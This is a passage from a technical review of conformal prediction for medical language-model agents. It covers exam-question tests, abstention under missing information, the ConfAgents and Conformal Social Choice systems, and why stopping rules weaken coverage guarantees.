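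Ordinary split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a missing diagnosis and 0 otherwise. With 19 cases and α = 0.10, the formula requires an average loss of at most 5.3%, which allows one miss in 19, so the threshold is again the 18th smallest score. The loss can also reflect how much an error matters. A hospital could count a missed collapsed lung as 1 and a missed old rib fracture as 0.1, whereas plain coverage counts both misses equally.

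The guarantee still applies only to the average over patients. An average loss of 10% could mean that every report misses a tenth of the findings, or that one report in ten is empty and the rest are complete. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. An agent that lists every possible finding for every patient has a loss of zero, so the hospital has to count false findings separately and decide how many its radiologists can tolerate.

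## Tests of single models on medical exam questions

Exam questions are the easiest place to try conformal prediction on a language model. Each comes with a short list of candidate answers and an official correct answer, so researchers don't have to compile the list or wait for a patient's final diagnosis. Kumar, Lu and colleagues ran the first such test in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), using LLaMA-13B, a model that is now long out of date. They found that the uncertainty shown by the prediction sets closely followed the model's accuracy. Ke, Lin and colleagues applied the method to medical exams in *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025), using four small models, and describe their work as the first of its kind.

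### What a random split can show

These tests all have much the same design. The researchers randomly split a few thousand questions, compute the threshold from one part and build prediction sets for the rest. The random split makes the calibration and test questions exchangeable, so coverage should be close to the target for any model. The informative results are the size of the sets and the accuracy of those that contain a single answer.

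The same design leaves out most of what could go wrong in a clinic. An exam question gives all the relevant facts in one paragraph, while patients forget to mention things. The right answer is always among the exam's options, but a patient's disease may not be on the agent's list. Exam writers also choose which diseases to ask about, so a rare disease may come up as often as a common one. The guarantee therefore extends only to other exam questions.

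### Scores from open and closed models

With an open model, the output layer is usually the best source of scores. The tester runs the model once per question, reads the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to add up to one. This takes some care. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) found that Jais, a model built for Arabic, often answered Arabic questions with an Arabic letter instead of A, B, C or D. The Latin letters received only 48% of the probability. Adding the Arabic letters raised the total to 93% and changed the predicted answer for 35% of the questions, though accuracy barely changed.

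Closed models give users access to fewer token probabilities than open models do. OpenAI's API returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens for GPT-4.1 but none for its reasoning models, so *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) had to leave the reasoning models out of part of its study.

One way around this is to ask the model for a percentage for each option, but stated probabilities often vary too little to be useful. Suppose a model is right half the time, like Mistral-7B in the test by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, and always writes 97% for its choice and 1% for each of the other three options. The right answer then has a score of 0.03 in half the calibration questions and 0.99 in the other half. At a 90% target the threshold is 0.99, so every set contains all four options. Mariya also cites work by Abouzahir and colleagues (2026) in which stated confidence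 was negatively correlated with correctness on Arabic medical questions.

The other way is to ask the same question many times and use the frequency of each answer as its probability, as Ke and colleagues did. In *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, Yang and Liu (2025) drew 20 answers per question from six open models and compared the uncertainty computed from the frequencies with that computed from the output layer. They measured both by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the average AUROC was 0.599 for the output layer and 0.598 for the frequencies. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian entrance exams, it was 0.618 for the output layer and 0.626 for the frequencies.

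The frequencies performed almost as well as the output layer's probabilities, but neither separated right answers from wrong ones well. The similar performance is expected, because each sampled answer was a single token drawn from the output layer's distribution, which made the frequencies noisy estimates of the same probabilities. The experiment doesn't show whether frequencies would do as well for a closed reasoning model, which works through an argument before each answer. Its frequencies measure how often different arguments end at the same option.

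*API Is Enough* (2024) points out that frequency scores also bunch on a few values, and adds two finer measures of uncertainty to spread them out. An option with a true probability of 5% has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 samples, in which case it gets the worst possible score. If the right answer is missing from the samples for more than a tenth of the calibration questions, the threshold for 90% coverage has to admit every option.

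More samples don't help when the model is consistently wrong. If it picks a wrong option 60% of the time and the right one 40%, repeated sampling only makes the wrong option more likely to win the majority. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, therefore ranks the answers by frequency and calibrates on the rank of the right one. If the right answer often ranks second, the prediction sets include the top two answers. Mouzouni's early-stopping rule cuts the number of queries by about half, though the tests used general questions, not medical ones.

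### Arabic and English exam questions

Mariya's study, from November 2026, describes the prediction sets in the most detail. It covers Jais-adapted-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two open models that can run on one modest graphics card after compression. The models answered 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA, with four options each, and 4,927 Arabic questions from MedAraBench, with four to six options each.

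Mariya repeated the experiment over 100 random splits. Each split used a quarter of the questions to fit a temperature, a quarter to set the conformal threshold and half to test the prediction sets. The temperature is a single constant that divides a model's raw scores to bring its probabilities closer to its actual accuracy. The 24 settings combined two models, two languages, three coverage targets, and probabilities before and after temperature scaling. Average coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all of them. However, a hospital would have only one split, and for Qwen in English with a 90% target, coverage on a single split could be anywhere from about 86% to 93.5%.

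The sets themselves were mostly large. At a 90% target, with scaled probabilities:

| Model and language | Accuracy | Average share of options in the set | Sets with every option | Singletons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 63% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 78% | 40% | 5% |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 86% | 55% | 1% |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 89% | 67% | 0.2% |

Jais's coverage was as good as Qwen's, but its Arabic sets are almost worthless, because choosing 90% of the options at random would reach the same coverage. Mariya doesn't attribute the gap between the two exams to Arabic, because they also differ in subject, level and number of options.

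The study also shows that better-calibrated probabilities can leave the average set size unchanged. Before scaling, Qwen's confidence on the English questions averaged 95%, although it answered only 56% of them correctly. Scaling removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error across the four combinations of model and language, yet Qwen's English sets contained 2.51 options on average both before and after. However, sets with one option fell from 30% to 23% of the total, and sets with every option fell from 33% to 25%.

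With raw probabilities, Qwen's singletons were correct 83.8% of the time in English and 70.8% in Arabic. Scaling raised these figures to 86.7% and 78.1%. All four are below 90%, but the error rates are well within the upper limit that follows from the theorem. In English, the raw singletons made up 30% of the sets but about half of the misses.

Answering only the questions the model is most confident about works about as well. When Qwen answered only the 20% of English questions it was most confident about, 9.8% of its answers were wrong, roughly the error rate a user might have expected from singletons. In Arabic, the error rate for the top 20% was still 35.4%, so no cut-off Mariya tried made the model's answers safe to accept on that exam.

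Coverage also varied by subject. For Qwen with scaled probabilities, it ranged from 81% to 96% in English and from 78% to 96% in Arabic. It was lowest on the 128 Arabic surgery questions, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a shortfall. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared uncertainty measures, including conformal prediction, for ten models and likewise found that the measures' reliability depends on clinical specialty and question type.

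### Missing information and the option to abstain

In a clinic, it is more dangerous when the information needed for a diagnosis is missing. Machcha and colleagues simulated this with 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini to identify the fact that mattered most for each answer and rewrite the question without it. They then tested both versions with and without an option to abstain, which gave four variants of each question. They calibrated on 30% of the questions and built prediction sets at a 90% coverage target with two scores, one minus the answer's probability and the cumulative score of adaptive prediction sets.

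These are the average set sizes on MedQA with the first score and no worked examples in the prompt. The original questions have five options.

| Model | Accuracy, original question | Original | Key fact removed | Abstain option added | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 1.94 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 2.54 | 3.08 | 2.95 | 3.72 |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 2.06 | 2.71 | 2.50 | 3.48 |
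| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 2.32 | 2.74 | 2.70 | 3.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 3.26 | 3.73 | 4.59 | 4.68 |

Machcha and colleagues conclude that the abstain option raises uncertainty far more than missing information does. That holds for the typical model in their study, but many of the models were small. For the first four models in the table, removing the key fact enlarged the sets more, by a wide margin for GPT-4.1. Part of the abstain option's effect also arises because adding a sixth option raises the maximum set size.

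The widening of the sets is encouraging because the models rarely abstained when a fact was missing. The GPT models never abstained under any condition. Human annotators reviewed 49 of the questions with a missing fact and judged that a clinician would defer or ask for more information on 38 of them. The Qwen models tested on these questions abstained on five of those 38. A rule that escalates questions with large sets could catch some of those that a model answers when it should abstain.

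However, the experiment doesn't show that such a rule would work on an unexpectedly incomplete case, because each variant's threshold was computed from questions with the same change. A hospital would calibrate on ordinary records, so the guarantee would not cover a patient who had left out something important.

Set sizes for closed models also depend heavily on the prompt. With four worked examples, GPT-4.1 answered 83.55% of the MedQA questions correctly whether or not the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. But with the first score, its sets averaged 4.56 options when the prompt asked for reasoning and 2.21 when it didn't. A likely reason is that asking for reasoning pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter. When that letter was wrong, the right answer had a probability close to zero, so the threshold had to be loose enough to admit almost every option. The cumulative score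 gave the opposite result, with an average of 2.37 options when the prompt asked for reasoning and 4.38 when it didn't. The researchers say GPT-4.1 needs further study. Some of their step-by-step results for GPT models are also identical to four decimal places with and without the key fact, which suggests a copying error.

Other researchers have studied abstention without conformal prediction and found the same reluctance. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from standard medical questions and added an "I abstain" option, with a warning about the clinical consequences of a wrong choice. State-of-the-art models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models and found that they abstained less when the option was worded as a request for help than when it was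 a plain rejection of the answers. The drop was largest for frontier models. When the choice was between one wrong answer and asking for help, the models asked for help 36% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

If the right answer is missing from the list, a prediction set with only one option is certain to be wrong. The model's output-layer probabilities may still indicate a problem. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right option, Llama-3-8B's output-layer probabilities were far lower than the ones it stated. Sets built from the output-layer probabilities would often have been large, whereas sets built from the stated ones would have been misleadingly small or, after calibration, uninformative for every question.

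### Medical knowledge or familiar questions

Small prediction sets show that a model does well on a certain kind of question, but medical knowledge is only one possible reason, because the question format also helps. In the MedMCQA questions that Mariya used, A is the right answer 33.7% of the time, so always choosing A beats random guessing. Jais picked C for 60% of the Arabic questions, though C was right for only 24%. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* tested 21 models on exams restructured to reduce the value of guessing, and found that the design of the test strongly affected the results.

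Familiarity with the questions is harder to rule out, because MedQA has been public for years and models may have seen its questions during training. *CLEAR* cites drops in accuracy of up to 38% on MedQA when "None of the other answers" replaces the right option. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should choose the replacement, since the diagnosis is no longer listed. In the missing-fact experiment by Machcha and colleagues, GPT-4.1 still answered 69% of the MedQA questions correctly without the most important fact, although the annotators thought that a clinician would usually have deferred. Some of those answers may be sensible guesses, made easier by the list of options, but recall of the original question would produce the same result.

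AMBOSS offers a partial check because its questions are private and therefore less likely to be in the training data. They have about 5.7 options on average, so the fair comparison is the share of options in each set, again with the first score and no worked examples:

| Model | Accuracy, MedQA | Accuracy, AMBOSS | Share of options in the set, MedQA | Share of options in the set, AMBOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
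| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 76.4% | 39% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 66.6% | 51% | 53% |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 55.0% | 41% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 56.9% | 46% | 57% |

The two GPT models' prediction sets are only slightly larger on AMBOSS than on MedQA, which is hard to explain if their results come mainly from memorised MedQA questions. Phi-4 and Llama do much worse on AMBOSS, either because they had seen more of MedQA or because the AMBOSS questions are harder for small models. The stronger models' small sets probably reflect a good deal of real medical knowledge, with some help from the question format and familiar material, but these tests can't show how much each contributed.

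Conformal prediction does not protect against the effects of memorisation. If a model has memorised a tenth of the questions, a random split will leave about a tenth of both the calibration set and the test set memorised. The threshold becomes stricter and the prediction sets shrink, but coverage on the test still meets its target. Patients in a clinic will not have been in the training data, so this threshold would leave out the right diagnosis more often than the test suggested.

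Better models will also make this kind of test less useful. Once a model answers more than 90% of the questions correctly, its top answer alone meets a 90% coverage target, and nearly every prediction set contains one answer or none. Researchers then have to set a higher target or find harder cases. Several have gone on to test teams of agents on exam questions.

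## Experiments with teams of agents: when to consult and when to call a human

When a prediction set contains several diagnoses, the case can go to more agents or to a human. ConfAgents, a system that Zhao and colleagues released in August 2025, passes such cases to a team of specialist agents. Conformal Social Choice, which researchers at Amazon Web Services and the bank HSBC published in April 2026, starts with a team and passes the cases it can't settle to a human. Consulting agents takes computing time and calling a human takes working hours, so what matters in practice is how much of either a prediction set can save without letting too many wrong answers through. Both groups used multiple-choice questions, so the limits of exam questions described earlier apply here too.

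### How ConfAgents decides whether to consult

ConfAgents handles a question in up to six steps:

1. A main agent picks an answer and writes down a probability for every option. The prompt asks for numbers that add up to one, so these are stated probabilities.
2. The system looks up similar questions with known answers in its knowledge base. It computes a threshold from the main agent's scores on those questions, using one minus the probability and an error level of 0.05.
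3. If exactly one option passes the threshold, the system returns it and stops.
4. If several options pass, the main agent works out which medical fields they belong to and recruits a specialist agent for each field.
5. Each specialist writes three search queries, retrieves passages from the Merck Manual (a standard medical reference work) and writes a report. If its judgement is still ambiguous, it refines the queries and searches again, up to three times.
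6. The main agent reads the reports alongside its own first judgement and chooses a final answer.

For the chest-pain patient whose set contains reflux and acute coronary syndrome, the system would recruit a gastroenterology agent and a cardiology agent. Both are the same language model with different instructions. They work separately, without debating, which Zhao and colleagues list as a weakness. The rules also have a small gap, because they cover sets of one or several options but not the empty set, which this score can produce.

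### What the consultations bought

Zhao and colleagues compared ConfAgents with a single model and with four earlier agent teams on MedQA, the collection of licensing questions:

| Method | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Seconds per question, GPT-4o | Accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 | Seconds per question, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, no examples | 56.8% | 1.2 | 65.7% | 6.7 |
| Single model, two worked examples | 72.4% | 1.2 | 63.6% | 5.5 |
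| MDAgents | 75.1% | 25.2 | 67.3% | 94.9 |
| ReConcile | 78.1% | 46.1 | 66.1% | 189.8 |
| MedAgents | 78.8% | 70.2 | 68.2% | 126.1 |
| ColaCare | 79.9% | 56.7 | 71.4% | 140.8 |
| ConfAgents | 80.2% | 9.1 | 75.7% | 65.7 |

With GPT-4o, ConfAgents was about as accurate as the best of the other teams and roughly three to eight times as fast. Each test set had only 100 questions, and the standard deviation of the accuracy figures is about 3.6 percentage points, so the 0.3-point lead over ColaCare is too small to be meaningful. ConfAgents also led a single model with two worked examples by nearly eight points, but even that could be partly luck. The single model took about an eighth of the time ConfAgents did.

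The figures also vary within the paper. In a comparison of underlying models, ConfAgents with GPT-4o scores 77.0% on MedQA instead of 80.2%, with the same average time. MedAgents scores 58.8% in an introductory comparison and 78.8% in the main results, possibly because Zhao and colleagues prepared a normal and a hard set of questions. Results on other benchmarks are mixed. With DeepSeek-V3, ConfAgents leads the next-best method by eight points on questions from African medical exams, but trails MedAgents by more than four on the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test.

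The best evidence for selective consultation comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues switched off parts of the DeepSeek-V3 version:

| Version | Accuracy on MedQA | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| ConfAgents | 75.7% | 65.7 |
| Consults on every question | 76.5% | 193.3 |
| Simple confidence cut-off in place of the prediction set | 67.8% | 109.9 |
| Specialists search only once | 65.5% | 10.8 |

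ConfAgents used 34% of the time and 36% of the tokens of the version that consults on every question, which suggests that it sent about a third of the questions to the specialists. The version that always consults scored only 0.8 points higher, well within the noise, so the other questions apparently didn't need specialists.

The simple cut-off triggered more consultations, yet its accuracy was eight points lower, so it must have accepted many confident wrong answers while sending easy questions to the specialists. But this was only one possible cut-off, and a better one might have closed the gap. When the specialists could search only once, accuracy was the same as for a single model working alone, so nearly all the benefit came from the repeated searches.

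Fourteen medical and doctoral students also compared the systems' written answers to 16 questions without knowing which system wrote each answer, and preferred those from ConfAgents 95.5% of the time. This supports the quality of the explanations but provides little evidence about whether ConfAgents consulted on the right cases.

### The error level as a cost dial

In ConfAgents, a smaller α gives larger prediction sets, so more questions go to the specialists. When Zhao and colleagues raised α, processing time dropped sharply on all four of their benchmarks, while accuracy declined gradually. They chose 0.05 as a good balance between speed and accuracy.

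α also sets the miss rate. A hospital that raises it from 0.05 to 0.20 to save money on computing also accepts that one in five first sets may lack the right diagnosis. If the hospital chooses α based only on computing cost and average accuracy, it hasn't considered whether that miss rate is acceptable.

The savings also depend on the models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, and today's models are much stronger. If a model answers nearly every exam question correctly by itself, a team has little room to improve on it. Several of the ConfAgents researchers later worked on *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared six designs for medical agent teams with single models on six datasets. It used newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Teamwork helped in some combinations of model and dataset, but many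 teams scored lower than the single model when that model was already strong.

### Does the guarantee hold for ConfAgents?

Zhao and colleagues describe ConfAgents' prediction sets as statistically guaranteed to contain the right answer at the chosen rate. The standard theorem doesn't support this guarantee because of how the system picks its calibration questions.

ConfAgents builds a separate calibration set for each new question from the questions most similar to it, which breaks exchangeability. The set depends on which question is new, so swapping it with one of the calibration questions would produce a different set. Localized calibration, covered earlier, has an extra step to correct for this, but ConfAgents uses the plain threshold.

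Picking similar questions is still sensible, but at α = 0.05 the threshold needs at least 19 of them to exclude anything, and a rare disease may not have that many close precedents. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the system's confidence may be unreliable for cases unlike those in its knowledge base.

Even a valid guarantee would apply only to the first prediction set, not to the final answer. After a consultation, the main agent can choose any of the original options, including one that the set excluded. It then gives its answer an uncalibrated confidence label of high, medium or low.

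If the first sets reached 95% coverage with DeepSeek-V3, wrong singletons could account for at most 5 errors per 100 questions. ConfAgents got about 24 per 100 wrong, so at least about 19 errors must have come from the roughly 33 consulted questions. More than half of the consultations would then have ended in a wrong answer. If they went better than that, coverage must have been below 95%.

Measuring coverage would show whether ConfAgents' sets contain the right answer 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues say their sensitivity analysis will use coverage and average set size, but they report only accuracy and processing time, so there is no published evidence that the guarantee holds on any benchmark. The experiments do support using the prediction sets to sort easy questions from hard ones, which is useful.

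ConfAgents also cannot decline to answer a question, however badly the consultation went. Zhao and colleagues leave the option of calling a clinician to future work.

### When agents agree on a wrong answer

A team of agents that always answers needs a rule for when to end its discussion. The obvious rule, which human teams also use, is to stop when everyone agrees. But language models influence one another, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

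Zhu and colleagues looked for such failures in 14,400 cases, using a language model to check each step of the discussion. In 98% of the cases, the model found agents repeating their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. In 29%, the final decision relied on an agent's role, such as "cardiologist", instead of the evidence. In 5%, the team dropped a correct minority view in favour of a wrong consensus.

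These rates are probably somewhat too high, because medical experts checked 200 of the failures the auditor flagged and disagreed with 48. But even a few per cent of suppressed correct answers is a serious problem for a diagnostic team, because the doctor who reads the final report sees only the agents' agreement.

### How Conformal Social Choice works

Conformal Social Choice replaces agreement with a calibrated threshold. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate each question. In the first round, each model reasoned alone and assigned a probability to every option. In each of three further rounds, it read a summary of all three models' previous reasoning and probabilities and could revise its own. A full debate therefore took 12 model calls.

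After each round, the system takes the unweighted average of the three models' stated probabilities for each option. It then applies split conformal prediction to the averages as if they came from a single model. Each round has its own threshold, computed from the same round of debates on the calibration questions. If only one option passes, the system answers automatically. If several pass, it hands them to a human as a shortlist, and if none pass, a human reviews the question from scratch.

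Suppose the three agents give reflux probabilities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, and give acute coronary syndrome 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09. Each agent splits the remaining 0.01 equally between pulmonary embolism and chest-wall pain. The averages are 0.94 for reflux, 0.05 for acute coronary syndrome and 0.005 for each of the others. All three agents favour reflux, so a rule based on agreement would return it.

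On the health questions in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the final-round threshold at α = 0.05 kept any option with an average probability of at least 0.008. Acute coronary syndrome stays in the set at that threshold, so a human sees the case. At α = 0.10 the minimum was 0.06, so acute coronary syndrome would drop out and the system would return reflux without calling a human.

The cut-off is as low as 0.008 because debate makes the agents more confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. When the team is confidently wrong, the right answer's average probability falls close to zero, so the cut-off has to let in very unlikely options to include the right answer often enough. On the health questions, the average set at α = 0.05 grew from 3.7 options in the first round to 4.1 in the last. At α = 0.10, which allows sets to miss the right answer more often, the average shrank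 from 1.7 to 1.4.

### Results on the health questions

The health questions come from MMLU-Pro, a general exam benchmark with up to ten options per question. They test biomedical knowledge as well as clinical reasoning, so not all of them ask for a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues used 409 for calibration and 409 for testing. In the table, a question counts as settled in the first round in which its set has exactly one option:

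| Round | Coverage, α = 0.05 | Settled so far, α = 0.05 | Accuracy of newly settled, α = 0.05 | Coverage, α = 0.10 | Settled so far, α = 0.10 | Accuracy of newly settled, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.3% | 20.3% | 91.6% | 91.4% | 50.4% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 96.1% | 28.4% | 100% | 91.4% | 60.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 95.8% | 31.6% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 34.2% | 72.7% | 89.0% | 72.4% | 71.4% |

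Coverage is close to the target in every round, as it should be with a random split. At α = 0.05 the system settled 34.2% of the questions, and Wang and colleagues report 93.0% accuracy on them. When the agents instead stopped once they agreed, they settled 93.4% of the questions at 84.8% accuracy. Both accuracy figures exclude questions settled in the final round. Including those lowers the conformal figure to about 91.4% (128 of 140 correct).

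The higher accuracy is a selection effect, as Wang and colleagues make clear, so it doesn't mean that the agents reasoned better. They held the same debates, but the threshold kept the system from acting on most of them.

The choice between the two error levels comes down to how much human review a clinic can afford. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
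| Settled automatically | 140 of 409 | 296 of 409 |
| Wrong among those settled | 12 (8.6%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Sent to a human | 269 | 113 |
| Average model calls per question | 9.6 | 6.6 |

Moving from 0.05 to 0.10 avoids 156 human reviews but adds 19 wrong automatic answers. That might be a good trade-off on exam questions. In a clinic, it would depend on what the 19 errors were, and the table counts all errors equally.

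At α = 0.05, a human still has to deal with two-thirds of the questions, and the final-round sets with more than one option contained more than five on average. At α = 0.01, the system settled only 2.4% of the questions, and its sets averaged 8.8 options from the second round onwards, so the reviewer would get almost the complete list back.

Debate improved accuracy only slightly on these questions. A simple majority vote was right 79.3% of the time after the first round and 80.7% after the fourth, a gain of 1.4 points from nine extra model calls per question. The extra rounds let the system settle more questions, but its answers to those questions were wrong much more often than the answers it settled on in the first round.

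### Catching wrong agreements

By the final round, all three agents agreed on 402 of the 409 health questions, but 67 of the agreed answers were wrong. In 46 of those 67 cases, the agents had disagreed at first and then persuaded one another of the wrong answer. These 46 cases were almost a third of the 145 questions on which the agents initially disagreed.

At α = 0.05, the final-round prediction set held back 88.1% of the wrong agreements and 69.3% of the right ones by including at least one other option. A human would have to review 291 unanimous answers to find 59 errors, and eight wrong answers would still get through. This check applies only to the final round, and in practice the system might already have settled some of the 59 in an earlier round.

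A much simpler rule did about as well. Wang and colleagues also tried acting whenever the top average probability was at least 0.95, with no calibration at all:

| Final-round rule | Wrong agreements held back | Right agreements held back | Answers released | Accuracy of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction set, α = 0.05 | 59 of 67 | 232 of 335 | 111 | 92.8% |
| Top probability at least 0.95 | 55 of 67 | 179 of 335 | 168 | 92.9% |

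The fixed cut-off released one and a half times as many answers at the same accuracy. Because it released more answers, it also let four more wrong ones through. Two other rules, which used the calibration questions to aim for 95% accuracy, caught nearly every wrong agreement but also held back 87% and 97% of the right ones. Across all eight subjects in the benchmark, the four rules caught between 79% and 82% of wrong agreements.

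Wang and colleagues therefore see the advantage of conformal prediction in what the human receives rather than in better error detection. The human gets a list of the options the team hasn't ruled out, and such lists contain the right answer at a known rate. With the fixed cut-off, the human learns only that the team wasn't sure. The cut-off of 0.95 also happened to suit these three models, which nobody could have known without testing it on labelled questions.

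The mathematics results show a risk of using stronger models. The agents got about 94% of those questions right, so their top answer alone almost met the 95% coverage target. The threshold could therefore be strict, and the prediction sets held back only 4 of the 35 wrong answers the agents agreed on. Similarly, as a diagnostic team improved, it would make fewer errors, but at an unchanged α it would pass on a larger share of them without review. A clinic that upgrades its models also has to lower α if it wants to catch the remaining errors.

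### Why stopping at the first singleton weakens the bound

The coverage theorem applies to Conformal Social Choice in any round chosen in advance. If a clinic always uses the set from the fourth round, at most 5% of all cases can end in a wrong singleton at α = 0.05. But the system checks for a singleton after every round and stops at the first one, so it can stop on a wrong answer in any of up to four rounds.

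The size of the damage is easy to bound. A wrong automatic answer in round t requires the set in round t to miss the right answer, and this happens in at most α of all cases. Adding the four rounds gives

P(automatic answer is wrong) ≤ α + α + α + α = 4α.

The limit on wrong automatic answers is 20% of all cases at α = 0.05 and 40% at α = 0.10. The error rate among the settled cases can be higher, because its limit is the overall limit divided by the share of cases settled. With 34.2% of the questions settled, an overall limit of 20% allows up to 58% of the automatic answers to be wrong.

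The actual results were far better than the bound, with wrong automatic answers in 2.9% of all health questions at α = 0.05 and 7.6% at α = 0.10. The bound is loose because it sums failures across the four rounds as if each fell on a new question, when the rounds mostly fail on the same ones. Still, these rates describe only these 409 questions, and Wang and colleagues state that stopping at the first singleton has no coverage guarantee.

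A clinic could restore the original limit by using α/4 in each round. For a total of 5%, each round would run at 0.0125, close to the 0.01 at which the system settled almost nothing.

A less wasteful method would run all four rounds on each calibration case, record the right answer's worst score in any round, and compute a single threshold from those scores. The right answer would then be in all four sets for at least 95% of new cases, so the guarantee would hold whenever the debate stopped. The threshold would be looser than for any single round, though probably not as loose as with α/4. Wang and colleagues mention this sort of simultaneous calibration as a promising next step but haven't tested it.

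### A budget for wrong actions

Two months later, several of the same researchers dropped prediction sets in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). They instead bounded how often the system acts and is wrong, which matters more directly to a clinic. The user sets a budget for such errors, and the rule is meant to stay within it at whatever point the debate stops.

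After each round, the system reduces the debate to two numbers, the top average probability and its lead over the runner-up. It finds the 128, 256 and 512 calibration debates with the most similar numbers in that round and calculates how often the leading answer was right in each group. It then subtracts two allowances from each share, one for differences between those debates and the new case and one for chance. If the highest of the three results exceeds a threshold derived from the budget, the system acts. Otherwise it continues the debate, or calls a human if the fourth round has ended.

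The allowance for chance covers all four rounds and all three neighbourhood sizes together, which solves the problem of repeated checking. But the method needs assumptions that ordinary conformal prediction doesn't. Debates with similar numbers must have similar accuracy, and the two numbers must capture nearly everything relevant about the debate. The researchers allow two percentage points for what the numbers leave out. They offer diagnostic checks that can reveal a bad choice, but passing them doesn't prove that the choice was good.

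Across all eight MMLU-Pro subjects, the rule acted on 71.1% of the questions with 93.9% accuracy, and only 4.4% of all questions ended in a wrong action. The declared budget was 38%, but a system that acted on every question would also have met it, because the debates ended in a wrong answer only 16% of the time. On all six benchmarks in the study, the budget was larger than the error rate of always answering, so the formal limit ruled out very little.

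The allowance for chance is the main reason for such large budgets. With 512 neighbours and the researchers' settings, it comes to 7.6 percentage points. Even if all 512 similar debates had ended correctly, the system could certify only 92.4% accuracy. With the other reserves added, the system could never act on a budget below about 13%. A hospital that wanted to limit wrong automatic diagnoses to 1% or 2% would need many more calibration cases.

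Here too, a simple confidence cut-off matched the elaborate rule, with 93.8% accuracy when tuned to act on the same share of questions. The researchers argue for the new method on the grounds that it sets the operating point from a declared budget before deployment, without searching for a cut-off for each task.

### Calibrating the pipeline as it will run

A threshold is valid only for the process that produced its calibration scores, and talking to other agents changes a model's scores even when the question stays the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) set thresholds using models that answered alone and found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the models' peers all agreed on a wrong answer.

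This is why Wang, Xie and colleagues, in the conference abstract of *From Debate to Decision*, argue for calibrating the whole pipeline's output rather than each agent's. They set their thresholds using full debates between the same three models that later answer the test questions. If the agents tend to talk one another into errors, they do so on the calibration questions too, and the threshold loosens to compensate.

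The stopping rule is also part of the pipeline. Wang and colleagues calibrated each round as it would run, but not the decision to stop at the first singleton prediction set, so their guarantee does not cover that decision.

Calibrating the whole ConfAgents pipeline would mean running full consultations, including searches, on the calibration cases. The main agent would have to give probabilities again after reading the reports. A second threshold, computed from these final probabilities, would then give a prediction set for the system's final answer, and cases with several diagnoses in this set could go to a clinician. The first threshold, used to select cases for consultation, would have to be computed from separate cases and stay fixed.

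Calibration is manageable for a research group but not trivial for a clinic. At 66 seconds per case, ConfAgents would take about nine hours to process 500 calibration cases. The 409 calibration debates for the health questions took 4,908 model calls. Someone also has to supply a confirmed diagnosis for every case.

Replacing one of the three debaters calls for recalibration, just as updating a single model does. Smaller changes to the team could also shift the probabilities, such as a different summary of the previous round or a new edition of the medical manual, since the specialists' reports depend on what they find in it.

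## Simulated consultations in which the agent chooses its questions

Simulated consultations test whether an agent can gather the facts it needs for a diagnosis. The agent starts with a little information and asks a question. After each answer it revises its list of diagnoses, then either asks another question or gives a final diagnosis. The answers come from a second language model playing the patient or from a stored record. The researchers know the right diagnosis, so they can count the agent's errors as well as its questions.

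Much of the evidence comes from two collections of cases. MediQ takes licensing questions from MedQA, splits each patient description into single facts and hides most of them, but keeps the four answer options. DDXPlus contains synthetic patients, each with one of 49 diseases, and gives both the true diagnosis and a reference differential, which is a weighted list of the diseases worth considering. Both are easier than a clinic in that the simulated patients never forget or misunderstand anything.

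### How choosing questions affects coverage

A random split makes the patients exchangeable, but not necessarily their scores, because the score of the true diagnosis depends on which questions the agent has asked so far. If the calibration consultations used different questions, their scores aren't comparable with the new patient's.

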